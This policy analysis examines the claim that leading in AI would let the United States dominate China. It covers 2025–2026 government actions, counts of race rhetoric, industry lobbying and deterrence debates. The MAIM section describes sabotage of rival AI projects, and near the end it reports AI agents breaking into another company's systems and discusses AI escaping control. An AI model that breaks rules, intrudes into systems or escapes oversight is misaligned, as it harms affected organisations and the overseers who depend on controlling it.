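The nearest thing to an official Manhattan Project began on 24 November 2025, when Trump ordered the Energy Department to start the Genesis Mission. He called for an effort comparable "in urgency and ambition" to the wartime project and said the country was in a race for global technology dominance. The department was to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models in a single platform. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems and 270 days to show the platform working on at least one.

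The purpose of the Genesis order was to use AI in scientific fields such as fusion, materials and biotechnology. It did not set AGI as a goal or merge private companies' laboratories. The Energy Department hoped to double the productivity of American research within ten years, or about 7 per cent growth a year. That would be remarkable, but far slower than the decade of progress in a year that Aschenbrenner predicted. Despite the comparison with the bomb, Genesis belongs with the economic form of the claim, because it would be worth doing even if China ran an equally good programme.

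### September 2026

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026. In January he had still thought a general halt unrealistic, but he now proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, coordinate on how fast to advance, and support cooperation between countries. Anthropic promised to let evaluators in without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and made the same promise about evaluators. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

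Someone who believes the AGI form of the claim can easily accept evaluators, because they barely reduce a lead. Slowing down is harder to accept, because a rival that doesn't slow down narrows the lead. Amodei's warning about self-improving AI makes this conflict worse, since it strengthens the case for both haste and caution.

Trump responded within two days with his post that whoever wins AI wins, and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he nonetheless signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but the companies signed voluntarily and no court can enforce it. The same day he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

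He then picked Jay Clayton, Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael and Scott Kupor to run a "Super Intelligence Force", which has no legal authority, as Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. "Super intelligence" had become the administration's preferred term for AI in general, so the name does not show that Trump had adopted Nick Bostrom's idea of a machine far beyond human ability. An official who says America must lead in super intelligence may mean no more than one who said in 2019 that it must lead in AI.

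Washington also brought the term "super intelligence" to its talks with China. American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations that month, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After Trump met Xi Jinping at the White House, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two leaders agreed to call AI super intelligence, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), but Beijing's statement called the talks an AI dialogue. The White House said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

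### November 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent outlined plans for the dialogue on 10 November, a week before Trump travelled to Shenzhen to meet Xi again. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said nobody should have illusions about their differences. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

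Governments can exchange testing methods and warn each other of accidents without narrowing a lead, so even officials who think a lead is decisive can agree to both. An agreement to slow down would test that belief, but neither government has proposed one. The warnings may still be valuable, because one side could mistake an AI accident for an attack and start a war, regardless of who is ahead.

The USCC published its next assessment on 18 November. Radio Free Asia reported that it made 30 recommendations, ten of them key. The two technology chapters listed in the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) cover data and China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from silicon wafers to model weights. Gertz, in *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*, quotes the commissioners' view that Beijing kept up cyber operations and influence campaigns against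 the United States while its diplomats worked on better relations. If so, the new dialogue has not made China less of a rival, though both countries could still want to avoid an accident.

The commissioners reported that the PLA was seeking Nvidia's best chips and that China still had much less computing power than the United States, mainly because of American export controls, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). Both findings are reasons against selling China more chips to win market share. The commissioners also found that Chinese companies were using Nvidia chips remotely, in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The commission had described this gap in the controls two years earlier, and the Commerce Department has now issued a rule meant to close it.

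Kuiken, by then vice-chair, had moved from arguing about AGI to arguing about data. In August 2026 the USCC warned that American companies had nearly exhausted the open internet as a source of training data, while China was collecting data from factories, vehicles and robots that nobody can copy from websites. According to the Chinese news site Guancha, Kuiken told Reuters that a national data strategy was the commission's most important recommendation. This argument is easier to test than his case for AGI, because if he is right, Chinese robots should improve faster than American ones. American firms could respond by collecting their own data. The argument is also about diffusion, because a country has to put machines to work in factories before it can learn from them.

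Two days after the USCC's report, Republican committee chairmen in the House made the economic form of the claim by comparing Chinese AI models with Huawei and ZTE telephone equipment (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Another House committee had warned in 2012 that this equipment was a threat, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to spend billions of dollars to remove it. The chairmen found that American companies already use Chinese models widely for similar reasons, and that no American model with published weights competes on both price and performance. They thought Beijing was giving the models away to make other countries dependent.

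The example shows that cheap technology can spread faster than governments react. It is less useful as a forecast, because a carrier has to send people up masts to replace its equipment, while a company that has downloaded a model can often switch to another in software, and the supplier can't turn off the copy it already has. The chairmen argue more convincingly that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. They also found that much of China's apparent progress came from extracting the abilities of American models. If that is true, American firms lose part of their lead each time they sell access to a better model.

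By the standard that Sacks and Krishnan set, these findings are bad news because American companies are using Chinese technology. But the political trend was towards withholding chips. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and members of both parties pressed for tighter export controls in the year-end defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A spying allegation involving a former executive of a large Nvidia customer had given them a new reason to do so, though China's foreign ministry called it groundless. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January 2027, had not ruled out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own powers.

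## Who repeated the claim, and can the repetition be measured?

Between 2012 and 2020, about one in 74 articles on AI in American news sources described it as a race or a contest. Calling AI a race is a looser idea than claiming that the leader will dominate, and a search for phrases cannot show whether a writer gave a reason. Other studies of who uses race language, and why, find that technology companies, senators and defence officials use it to ask for something, often public money or lighter regulation. Some critics conclude that these people don't believe what they say, which is much harder to show.

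### Counts of race language

For *Mainframes* (2020), CSET researchers searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019, published by the news agency Reuters, the American site Defense One and the journal *Foreign Affairs*. They looked for a "competition frame", which describes AI development as a race between two or more governments or companies. They counted military comparisons ("arms race"), historical ones ("Sputnik moment"), contests over territory or over resources such as talent, and any other rivalry. They also recorded whether each writer used the frame to explain the state of the world, to motivate a change or to criticise the frame itself.

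The number of articles using the frame grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before Putin's remark and China's plan. Most writers used the frame to explain. The people most often linked with uses meant to motivate came from technology companies, the Senate and the Pentagon in the United States, and from the French and Russian governments abroad. Chinese officials are not on that list, but a sample of English-language articles would probably miss many of them.

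A year later, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) took a much larger sample for CSET in *Contending Frames*. They searched 7.9 million articles from 325 news sources, found 125,567 that mentioned AI, and compared the competition frame with three others.

| Frame | What it describes | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | A race between countries or companies | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
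| World Without Work | AI replaces human labour | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic Gold Rush | AI creates great wealth | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer Robots | Weapons choose their own targets | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

Journalists wrote far more about AI in 2020, but the share of articles that described it as a race stayed roughly the same. The race frame was used 728 times that year, 43 per cent of the nine-year total. If those uses were 1.3 per cent of the year's AI articles, there were about 56,000 such articles, nearly half of the whole collection. In the previous eight years, the frame appeared in about 1.4 per cent of AI articles.

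Imbrie and colleagues noticed that specialist foreign policy writers used more varied language after 2015, while general news outlets settled on the language of competition. They suggest that the specialists' harder tone may have reached a wider public later. The timing is consistent with this, but they did not trace the language from one outlet to another.

Many of the 1,702 uses that Imbrie and colleagues counted were not about countries. PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases, accounted for 380 of them, more than any other source. Two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, added 129, so about 30 per cent of the total came from press releases. Imbrie and colleagues searched for AI within 20 characters of terms such as "arms race", "battle", "competition" and "strategic advantage". A software firm's offer of a strategic advantage through AI could therefore count as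 a use of the frame. An article that quoted only Putin's sentence about the ruler of the world probably would not count, because that sentence contains none of the listed terms.

A search also does not separate critics from believers. In July 2015, more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter against starting "a military AI arms race", and news reports of it would have raised the count for the peak year.

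A count also cannot distinguish an argument for the claim from a repetition of it. In January 2025 Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, told the Senate that people were calling DeepSeek's new model AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*). He was passing on other people's comparison, but a search would treat his remark the same as an article that explained why the comparison holds. Both CSET counts end before ChatGPT's release, so they also miss the years in which the AGI form of the claim reached Congress.

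### Hearings, speeches and Chinese texts

More recent studies mostly rely on close reading. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzes the themes in the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024. One theme, which it calls AI nationalism, is the belief that American companies build technology that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. Senators and industry witnesses shared this belief, but they did not always use China as a reason to leave companies alone. Senator Amy Klobuchar spoke of regulating in an "American way", and another speaker said something had to be done but warned against copying China's rules. In these passages, China is more an example of bad government than a rival that might take over the world.

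Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, examined 300,000 words from politicians, civil servants, companies, campaigners, academics and the public in the EU, Britain and the United States. He found that industry speakers describe AI as a journey that is also a race, always with the same logic, while campaigners and academics switch between many descriptions. Industry's consistency may help explain why the race story is easy to remember. It is weaker evidence of a coordinated campaign, because large companies employ people to keep their messages consistent on every subject.

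*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews what scholars and policy analysts have written about the comparison with the Cold War. It concludes that the comparison spread largely because officials and pundits treated AI as a matter of national security and ideology. Critics cited in the review say the comparison exaggerates China's abilities and serves commercial interests. The review covers experts' objections and doesn't measure how many people hold the view they object to.

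Takagi, like Wang and colleagues, sorted PLA articles in Chinese by the uses and risks of AI they discuss, so these surveys cannot be compared with CSET's counts of race language in English.

### The claim as a lobbying argument

"When the Chips Are Down" (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces what companies, investors and officials said about a race with China from 2017 to 2025 and compares their dated statements with the policies they were seeking. It concludes that the industry used the story of a race to avoid regulation, win military contracts and, in some cases, obtain controls on chips. Liu set out much of this history in Transformer.

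In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The plan China published that July described no such project. China could have had a secret one, but no public evidence of one has appeared.

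Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in April 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies, and said that restricting American work on face recognition would mean falling behind competitors with different rules. He was making an argument, since he named a mechanism, and China did go on to lead in face recognition. But he didn't explain why being second in face recognition would make the United States less powerful. He still made a similar case in August 2026, writing in favour of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote.

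On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Wang ran Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI systems and had won a $249 million deal with the Pentagon in 2022. His company therefore sold the kind of technology the Pentagon would be integrating. Wang had given a better reason to a House subcommittee, where he said that the country that integrates new technology into war-fighting fastest and most effectively wins. Historians of military change would largely agree with him.

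Some people who make the claim have moved between technology companies and the government. Jacob Helberg, who defended the USCC's proposal for a national AGI project, has advised the chief executive of Palantir, a large supplier of software to armed forces, and became an under secretary of state. Michael Kratsios went from Scale AI to running the White House science office.

Companies also used the claim against particular laws. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His main stated objection was that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how dangerously people might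 use them, so the veto is poor evidence that the warning about China worked.

OpenAI used the claim most thoroughly in its March 2025 comments to the White House on the AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal. It cited competition with China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and let developers train models on copyrighted material. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes similar language from other companies, including calls to "maintain U.S. AI leadership".

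The request about copyright shows how much the claim can be used to justify. If Chinese developers train on everything they can copy, while American developers must pay for protected text or do without it, American models may be somewhat worse. How much worse depends on how useful that text is, which OpenAI is in a good position to measure. Whether the difference threatens national security depends on how far a lead in AI decides national power, so someone who thinks a lead is decisive could use this argument to defend almost any concession.

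The AI Now Institute, a research group that criticises the power of large technology companies, has recorded these arguments in debates about competition law, data privacy and government support for AI. Since the mid-2010s, it says, industry has used the race to oppose a federal data protection law, the 2022 package of technology competition bills, and a bill on AI accountability. More recently, the same argument has been used to support public investment and subsidies.

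*China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) describes how the industry's allies were using the claim to defend data centres by 2026. The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, wrote that Beijing was trying to talk Americans into "handcuffing ourselves". The China scholar Samm Sacks thought Chinese state media was more likely to have taken advantage of an American dispute than to have started it.

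### From interest to insincerity

Some critics say that the people who repeat the claim do not mean it. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, published after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, calls the China threat "nothing more than a performative manipulation". Its evidence is largely that AI is unpopular, such as a Gallup poll in which 71 per cent of Americans opposed building AI data centres near them. An unpopular industry has a motive to point to a foreign threat, but it would have the same motive if the threat were real.

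A speaker's motive should affect how much weight a listener gives the claim, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a lead in AI is decisive. A company would make the claim 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 80 per cent of the time if it were false, because the claim is useful to the company either way. Hearing the company make it should raise the listener's estimate only to 0.4 × 0.9 ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8), or about 43 per cent. If the speaker instead stood to lose by making the claim, and would make it 50 per cent of the time if it were true and 10 per cent if it were false, the estimate should rise to about 77 per cent.

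The company's statement is therefore very weak evidence for the claim, but it doesn't lower the estimate below 40 per cent. Statements from ten more companies with the same incentive add very little, however often newspapers quote them. But if a company gives an argument, readers can check it without trusting the company.

An explanation based on companies' interests must also account for their disagreement over export controls. Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chips sold to China. Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". A trade association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also resisted stricter controls. The AI Now Institute says the race has also hurt the industry, because controls that officials justified by the race closed a huge market to firms such as Nvidia and Oracle.

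These positions fit the companies' commercial interests fairly well. Nvidia sells chips, while Anthropic buys them and competes with Chinese models. But companies on both sides stood to gain from what they recommended, so their motives are not evidence of which side was right. People with much less at stake also took sides. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress that China was "running several different AI races" and recommended export controls, though he thought the winner would be the country that turned AI into broad economic and social gains.

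Conduct is better evidence of insincerity than motive is. Meta paid for advertisements in 2025 saying that America must protect its "competitive edge" over China, after giving away the weights of its Llama models, which Chinese developers could download and build on. That looks odd for a company worried about China catching up. Meta could reply that free American models keep other countries from adopting Chinese ones, as some White House advisers believed. The report about Altman in 2017 is more damaging, because the official who called his claim a sales pitch had apparently considered it and found no basis for it. But this is one official's judgement, reported years later.

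Transformer accepts that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Some profited only after making the case. Leopold Aschenbrenner published his essay before launching his investment fund, though he may already have been planning the fund.

The critics have backers and interests too. Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned about global catastrophes and backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It also funds the centre where Yi-Ling Liu was a resident journalist, as her article discloses. It has funded CSET and RAND, which the article lists among the groups that appear to have shaped Biden's China policy, and once gave OpenAI $30 million. Its support for people on several sides of the argument suggests that its money did not dictate their conclusions, but a foundation worried about losing control of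 AI has a reason to welcome research that discourages a race.

Other critics have ties to the industry or campaign against it. Verity Harding, who directs a Cambridge project on AI and geopolitics, was DeepMind's first global head of policy. She calls the arms race "a self-fulfilling prophecy", according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. The AI Now Institute wants to curb the largest technology companies, so it gains if people stop believing a story that protects those companies. The critics' central factual claim is that China has not been racing to AGI. This claim rests on Chinese plans, budgets and computing centres, which people who distrust the critics can examine themselves.

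## Do the arguments for a decisive AI lead hold up?

The arguments for a decisive AI lead best support narrow claims. Better AI might let a country win a short, limited war before its rival could respond, and faster adoption might keep its economy ahead for decades. The claim that the first country to build AGI could permanently dominate a nuclear-armed rival is much harder to support, because the leader would have to turn software into usable power before the rival found a way to counter it. No leader in the historical cases that people cite managed this, though none of those cases involved a technology that could improve itself.

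### How long a lead has to last

Suppose one country is *L* months ahead of its rival in AI and needs *C* months to turn a new capability into working weapons, trained crews and a plan for using them. If the rival can respond as soon as it reaches the same capability, the leader has an advantage only if *L* is larger than *C*, and that advantage lasts *L* − *C* months. In a hypothetical case, a 12-month lead with an 18-month delay gives no advantage, because the rival catches up six months before the weapons are ready. If the delay is only 6 months, the leader has six months to act.

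This condition fits cyberattacks well, since a rival with equally good AI could start repairing its own networks at once. It fits a fleet of robot submarines less well. If the rival's only answer were to build the same fleet, it would also need 18 months, and the leader would be the only one with such a fleet for a year, from month 18 to month 30. But a rival might also respond without matching the leader's AI, by hiding its forces or threatening nuclear retaliation, and then even a long lead might not give the leader a period of advantage.

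Experts disagree widely about how long countries would take to put AGI to use. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the RAND analyst Karl Mueller assumed that economies, armies and governments would need more than a few years to absorb it. James Fearon argued that a long delay is likely, because even a brilliant idea for a drone swarm has to go through factories and thousands of small decisions, made by people who want different things and don't tell each other everything. If the delay is three years or more, a lead of one or two years would end before the leader could turn it into a decisive advantage.

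Automated research could shorten the delay. Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks it could make AI progress ten times faster, as do Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If 6 of the 18 months in the example are spent on design and 12 on building, testing and training, designing ten times faster cuts the total to 12.6 months, so a 12-month lead still opens no window. The leader would also have to speed up building, testing and training. Halving the time they take would cut the delay to 6.6 months and open a window of 5.4 months.

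An intelligence explosion would not necessarily lengthen the lead, *L*. If both countries speed up tenfold on reaching the same stage, the follower still reaches each stage 12 months after the leader, so *L* stays at 12. But the leader makes about ten years of ordinary progress in that time, so its systems would be far better than the follower's at any given moment, and perhaps harder to counter. *L* grows only if the follower goes through the same stages more slowly, for instance because it has fewer chips, and shrinks if the follower steals the leader's model. The AGI form of the claim therefore needs an intelligence explosion and either very fast factories and armies or a weapon that consists only of software.

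### The nuclear monopoly

The American nuclear monopoly is the closest thing to a historical test of the AGI form of the claim, because only one country had a weapon of a wholly new kind. The monopoly lasted from July 1945 to August 1949, but for most of that time the United States had few bombs and few bombers that could carry them. Its stockpile held about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. During those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy and blockaded West Berlin.

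In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied the planned atomic attack on Soviet cities and estimated that it would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The United States later built an arsenal that could have done far more damage, but by then the Soviet Union had bombs too. The American lead (*L* in the timing condition) lasted 49 months, which was shorter than the time needed to make it decisive (*C*).

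American leaders also chose not to attack the Soviet Union, though some people urged them to. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes. A different government might have listened, so the case is better evidence about what a monopoly could achieve in four years than about how a future leader would behave. The monopoly may still have discouraged a Soviet attack on western Europe, though nobody knows whether Stalin was planning one.

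A believer in the AGI form of the claim can object that bombs were slow to make, while anyone with enough chips can copy software in minutes. This difference matters if the decisive weapon is a cyberattack, but much less if the leader needs missile interceptors or underwater drones, which have to be manufactured.

### The Gulf War

The 1991 war against Iraq, Aschenbrenner's main example, is better evidence for the military form, because the side with better technology did win quickly and with few losses. Stephen Biddle's "Victory Misplaced" shows how much Iraqi mistakes contributed to that result. Many Iraqi crews heaped sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The sand did not stop American shells, and it showed gunners where to aim. The Iraqis also posted too few lookouts, so American tanks surprised even some of Iraq's best units.

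Biddle had evidence that technology was not enough. US Marines lost few people although many fought in older tanks. In exercises at home, well-equipped American units often lost to a skilled training force with older equipment. In computer simulations of one tank battle, 73 Easting, the attackers lost many more vehicles once analysts corrected the Iraqi mistakes. He concluded that better weapons make an enemy's mistakes more damaging, so a technological lead is worth most against an enemy who makes many of them.

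If Biddle is right, a lead in AI would help less in a war between the United States and China than the coalition's lead in technology did against Iraq in 1991. The best reply is that AI could supply skill as well as weapons. People's Liberation Army (PLA) officers hope that it will make up for weak commanders. If software planned the battle and robots carried out the plan, the country ahead in AI could have both of the coalition's advantages, better weapons and greater skill. But the country behind could also use software to direct its crews to dig in, which wouldn't require the best AI.

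Fearon expects AI to favour defenders on the ground, because better sensors and more firepower hurt whoever has to cross open terrain. He accepts that an early user of AI could seize land that a nuclear-armed opponent values little, or land from a country without nuclear weapons, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones. He also thinks a country could gain greatly in conventional war, at least briefly, if it could disable an enemy's communications and find every intruder in its own, but he does not know whether that is realistic.

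This may be the strongest version of the military form. It applies to a surprise attack with a limited aim, such as a Chinese attempt to take Taiwan, in which the first weeks matter most. A lead of a few months could be enough if the attacker had already built its ships and missiles. Fearon points out that cyberattacks could also make leaders more cautious, because neither side could be sure its own systems would work.

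### Diffusion and the industrial revolutions

Jeffrey Ding tested the economic version of the claim in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argued that spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy mattered more to a country's rise than the usual explanation, which is dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits before others can copy them. He also argued that this spread took decades and a large supply of ordinary engineers.

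Jeffrey Ding studied Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution, America's rise in the second, and Japan's challenge to the United States in the late twentieth century. France had excellent scientists in the first period, but Britain had more mechanics who could build and adapt iron machinery. Before 1914 Germany led in chemicals, yet the United States became the strongest economy because its factories made wider use of machine tools and interchangeable parts. Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, which is partly why Feigenbaum and McCorduck's warning sounded plausible. But Japan did not overtake the United States, which trained more software engineers and spread computers more widely through its economy.

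The three cases show that dominating a new industry does not reliably make a country the strongest economy. They also support a different version of the economic argument, in which a lead in adoption brings lasting power. But three cases are too few to prove a rule, and the countries differed in many other ways, including size. Michael Horowitz similarly argues that the armed forces that reorganise gain most.

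Hendrycks and colleagues make a stronger argument for the economic form than most politicians do. If AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, money spent on chips buys labour, and a country's power will depend on how good its AI is and how many chips it has. With equally good models, a country with four times as many chips could run about four times as many artificial workers. Ding could accept much of this, since a country needs chips to use AI widely. The argument favours the United States while it has far more computing power than China, but a country could buy chips and run somebody else's models on them.

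In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that the value of adopting AI depends on what is left after losses from accidents, misuse and social disruption. A country that gained 100 from AI and lost 50 in these ways would do worse than one that gained 80 and lost 20.

### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of military advantage from AI. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could cripple a rival's power grid or defeat its army but would still have to fear its nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it could ignore those weapons too. They describe much the same routes to a monopoly as Aschenbrenner does, and add elaborate deceptions to confuse an enemy. They write that a country with sole control of superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the Spanish conquerors were to the Aztecs.

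Fearon replies that to escape nuclear deterrence, the country leading in AI would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's weapons in one attack or stop nearly all of those that were launched. He thinks both would fail, because thousands of steps have to go right and nobody can rehearse them against a real enemy. In an invented example, an attacker that has to destroy 300 weapons, with an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each, would destroy them all only about 5 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent each, it would succeed about 74 per cent of the time, which still leaves roughly one chance in four that at least one weapon survives to hit a city.

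An attacker could combine the two methods. At a 99 per cent success rate, three weapons would survive on average, and a defence that stops nine in ten would stop all three about 73 per cent of the time. Few governments would risk several cities on those odds. The true odds would also be uncertain, because one hidden fault could make many attacks fail together and any simulation would depend on its assumptions.

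The defender can also change the odds. Fearon lists decoys, missiles that alter course at random, and command systems cut off from outside networks, with codes kept on paper. Submarines could move to inland waters such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters couldn't follow. A desperate government could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's territory, as criminals smuggle drugs. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences. Fearon thinks the only AI capability that could reliably defeat all these measures is something close to mind control.

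He therefore doubts that a lead would give one nuclear power much leverage over another. He says war between great powers used to resemble wrestling, which the stronger side wins, but nuclear weapons made it more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of destruction. The side that cares more can outbid the side with more weapons or a larger economy. North Korea has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, but the United States has not been able to make it give up its bombs.

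Fearon's argument has several weaknesses. His countermeasures take time and money, so the timing condition applies to them too, and a government that did not notice the danger might act too late. Some would themselves be dangerous, especially bombs hidden abroad and missiles that nobody can contact after launch. He also questions whether anyone can usefully define superintelligence when nobody can yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and give the example of viruses, which were hard to conceive of before modern medicine.

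They are right, but if nobody knows what a superintelligence could do, nobody can be confident that it would find the submarines or that it would fail to. Fearon's argument is much stronger against AI that resembles today's systems or a very capable human staff, because the physical and practical obstacles are known.

Mueller argues that what governments expect AI to do will matter more for stability than what it can do. A government that wrongly thought AI was about to make its missiles useless might launch an attack it would otherwise have avoided.

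### Theft, sabotage and preventive attack

A follower can act before the leader finishes, either by copying the leader's work, which shortens *L*, or by damaging it, which lengthens *C*. Soviet spies copied work from the Manhattan Project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to damage a leader's AI work, and the paper has become the usual starting point for debate about such sabotage.

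Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had both told Washington that America must win in AI. By April 2025, they and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, were arguing against a government project to seize a monopoly on superintelligence. They thought China would sabotage such a project rather than let the United States dictate to it or risk the project losing control of its AI, and that the United States would do the same to a Chinese project. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

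"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a series of increasingly serious attacks that a state could make on a rival's AI projects. The state would begin by spying on developers' messages and devices. It might then covertly corrupt a training run, which the victim might blame on a bug because such runs often go wrong anyway. Next would come open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then missiles against data centres, and finally threats to targets unrelated to AI. The paper estimates that burying a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars.

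This argument accepts that the AGI form of the claim might be true but concludes that no country would get the chance to benefit. Its critics doubt the threat it relies on. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examined that threat for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and one of them later wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that it "just isn't credible", because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons.

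Others point to differences from nuclear deterrence. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* observes that a nuclear attack unmistakably crosses a line, while AI improves gradually. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that rivals would struggle to see how far each other's projects had progressed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* concludes that the proposal does not yet meet the standard conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat.

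Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead into an advantage that nobody could overcome. That may be true, but a government that wants to stop a rival's project may not be able to. Suppose it sees a 30 per cent chance that the project will end in its own domination, which it counts as no worse than nuclear war, and a 15 per cent chance that a strike would start a nuclear war. If the strike would only delay the project and cut the risk of domination to 20 per cent, the chance of disaster after a strike is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.2, or 32 per cent, so the government should hold back. If the strike would end the project for good, the chance is 15 per cent, so it should attack. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) therefore depends on whether sabotage does lasting damage, which is hard to know in advance.

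Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless computers, particularly while most politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Mueller also points out that China may prefer to let American companies pay for the discoveries and then follow quickly.

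### If the claim is true, racing is more dangerous

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) starts from the assumptions of those who support a race, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and care above all about survival. It argues that these assumptions make a race a bad idea, even for the winner.

Their first reason is the risk of war. If the leader's project would end its rivals' nuclear deterrents, those rivals have good reason to attack it. The leader might avoid an attack if its rivals could steal the work and keep up, but then it would gain no decisive advantage. They think the leader could avoid both outcomes only if its rivals did not understand the danger, the project stayed hidden, or the race was so close that the rivals still expected to win. In a race that close, the leader would have no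 time for safety work.

Rendall and colleagues take no position on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence, but they argue that the danger would be greater if the claim were true. An AI that could defeat any army would threaten its own country if it escaped control, and it could get far ahead of every rival only by improving extremely fast, which would leave little time to test it. They cite evidence that AI systems already break rules to reach a goal, including the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

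Even if a democracy kept its superintelligence under control, the few people who commanded it could destroy that democracy. They would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and courts and legislatures would have little chance to restrain them if the project were secret and hurried. Partly for this reason, Aschenbrenner wanted soldiers rather than company executives in charge. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any existing institution could limit so much power.

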